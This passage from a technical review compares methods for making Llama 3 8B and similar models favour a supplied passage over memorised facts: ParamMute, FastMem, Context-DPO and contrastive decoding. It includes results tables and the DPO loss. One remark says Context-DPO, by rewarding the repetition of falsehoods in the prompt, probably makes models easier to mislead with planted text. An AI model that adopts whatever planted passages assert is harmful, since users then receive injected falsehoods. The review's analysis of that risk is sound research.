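Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CoFaithfulQA, their collection of cases where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. The figures are percentages averaged over six sources.

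| Version of Llama 3 8B | Answer from passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| FFNs off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training, FFNs on | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Training the model and switching off its FFNs each achieve most of the improvement alone. After training, switching off the FFNs raises the share of faithful answers by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though it removes a few more memorised answers.

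The model also relies on the silenced FFNs to read the passage. With the passage in the prompt, switching them off raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 7.4 to 46.9, and training then lowered it to 1.6. Switching off ten or more FFNs sharply reduced the share of answers taken from the passage. Without a passage, the trained model's perplexity on the correct answer was too large to compute, so an engineer would have to restore the FFNs and detach the adapter before using the model for anything else. The paper contradicts itself on questions where memory and passage agree, reporting in one place that suppression made the answers more probable and in another that it made them slightly less probable.

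ParamMute and FastMem both assume that FFNs carry memorised facts. ParamMute mutes the FFNs in layers 20 to 29, while FastMem trains the last FFN, which comes after them. If those layers do add the memorised answer, FastMem leaves their contribution in place and has to outweigh it. Muting them first would leave less for the training to outweigh, and the combination would be easy to test because both methods run on Llama 3 8B.

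Tang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with ParamMute's, because their adapters made the last FFNs change the prediction more while the model followed its passage more closely. The findings are compatible if what matters is which answer an FFN makes more likely. An adapter can change that, whereas ParamMute can only reduce the FFN's output.

### Teaching a preference for the passage in advance

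Context-DPO, which Bi and colleagues published in December 2024, trains the weights once and then answers at normal speed. For each ConFiQA question with a false passage, they wrote two responses. The faithful one reasons from the passage to its false answer, and the stubborn one reasons from real facts to the true answer. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then trains the model to favour the first:

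loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(faithful) / P_old(faithful) ) − log( P(stubborn) / P_old(stubborn) ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, P_old is the model before this training, and β limits how far the trained model moves from it. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful response and halves that of the stubborn one, the loss with β = 1 is −log 0.8 = 0.22.

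This raised Llama 3 8B's share of faithful answers from 35.8% to 69.7% on single facts, from 30.6% to 54.6% on chains with one false fact, and from 21.7% to 48.9% on chains that are entirely false. Qwen2 7B rose from 24.0% to 74.3% on single facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone raised Llama's share on single facts only to 36.9%. Bi and colleagues therefore conclude that the contrast with stubborn responses is necessary.

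Huang and colleagues found otherwise. Using their own training data and prompts, they raised the same model's score on single facts from 26.2% to 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. In their set-up, Context-DPO reached 81.8% and ParamMute 81.2%. On the chains, ParamMute beat Context-DPO by 4 to 7 points, but ordinary fine-tuning also beat Context-DPO by 3 to 4. ParamMute is a successor to Context-DPO in that its second loss also teaches a general preference for the passage, though it uses true passages to do so.

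Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark without passages, to check whether the training had damaged the models. The main score changed by less than 1.5 points for three of the four models and fell by 2.0 for the fourth, Mistral 7B. Bi and colleagues did not test ordinary retrieved passages or planted ones. The training rewards a model for repeating falsehoods from its prompt, so it probably makes the model easier to mislead with planted text.

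Anand and colleagues timed Context-DPO at 5.6 hours of training on 13,500 examples. FastMem could process about 12,000 passages of 2,500 tokens in that time, though on eight processors. A service that answers more questions than that would use less computation by training once, if the general preference works as well as training on the passage itself. It may come close, since Tang and colleagues' general adapter gave about two-thirds of the benefit of passage-specific ones.

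### No direct comparison with training on the passage

The papers on factorized decoding, ContextFocus, JuICE, ParamMute and Context-DPO do not include FastMem or any other method that trains on the supplied passage in their main comparisons. Only context-aware decoding has been compared directly with such a method, in FastMem's own tests.

The closest available comparison uses Llama 3 8B and altered passages from Natural Questions. FastMem raised the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 71.5%, while Bi and colleagues report a rise from 60.7% to 98.4% with Context-DPO. The two tests were scored differently, despite the similar starting points. Before training, 60.7% of replies in Bi and colleagues' test contained the substitute answer and 69.5% contained the original, so at least 30% contained both. The 98.4% is also far above the 82% of cases in which Longpre and colleagues' human reader picked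 the substitute answer. The gap between FastMem and Context-DPO is large enough to justify a proper test, but it does not show how much better Context-DPO is.

Scores on ConFiQA are even harder to compare between papers. Llama 3.1 8B without any special method averages 54.2 over the benchmark's three parts in Lee and colleagues' experiments, 26.0 in Anand and colleagues' and 15.4 in Huang and colleagues'. Differences in prompts and scoring rules change scores by as much as the gains the papers report.

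The table therefore compares the methods by cost, access and side effects.

| Method | What it changes | When the cost falls | Access needed | Questions without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Token probabilities | Every token: two runs | All next-token probabilities | 2.1 points lower on average |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Token probabilities | Every token: 3.1 times the generation time | All next-token probabilities | 0.8 points higher on average, but lower for four of six models |
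| ContextFocus | The state of one layer | Once: about 13 minutes | Internal states | Not tested |
| JuICE | A few attention heads | Once to choose heads, then two runs per answer | Internal states | No figure for steering towards the passage |
| ParamMute | Eight FFNs and an adapter | Once: adapter training | Internal states and weights | Contradictory reports; unusable without a passage |
| Context-DPO | Weights | Once: hours of training | Weights, during training | Small changes without a passage; ordinary passages not tested |
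| FastMem | The last FFN | Every passage: about 1.7 seconds for 2,500 tokens | Weights, for every passage | From 0.8 points lower to 2.3 higher |
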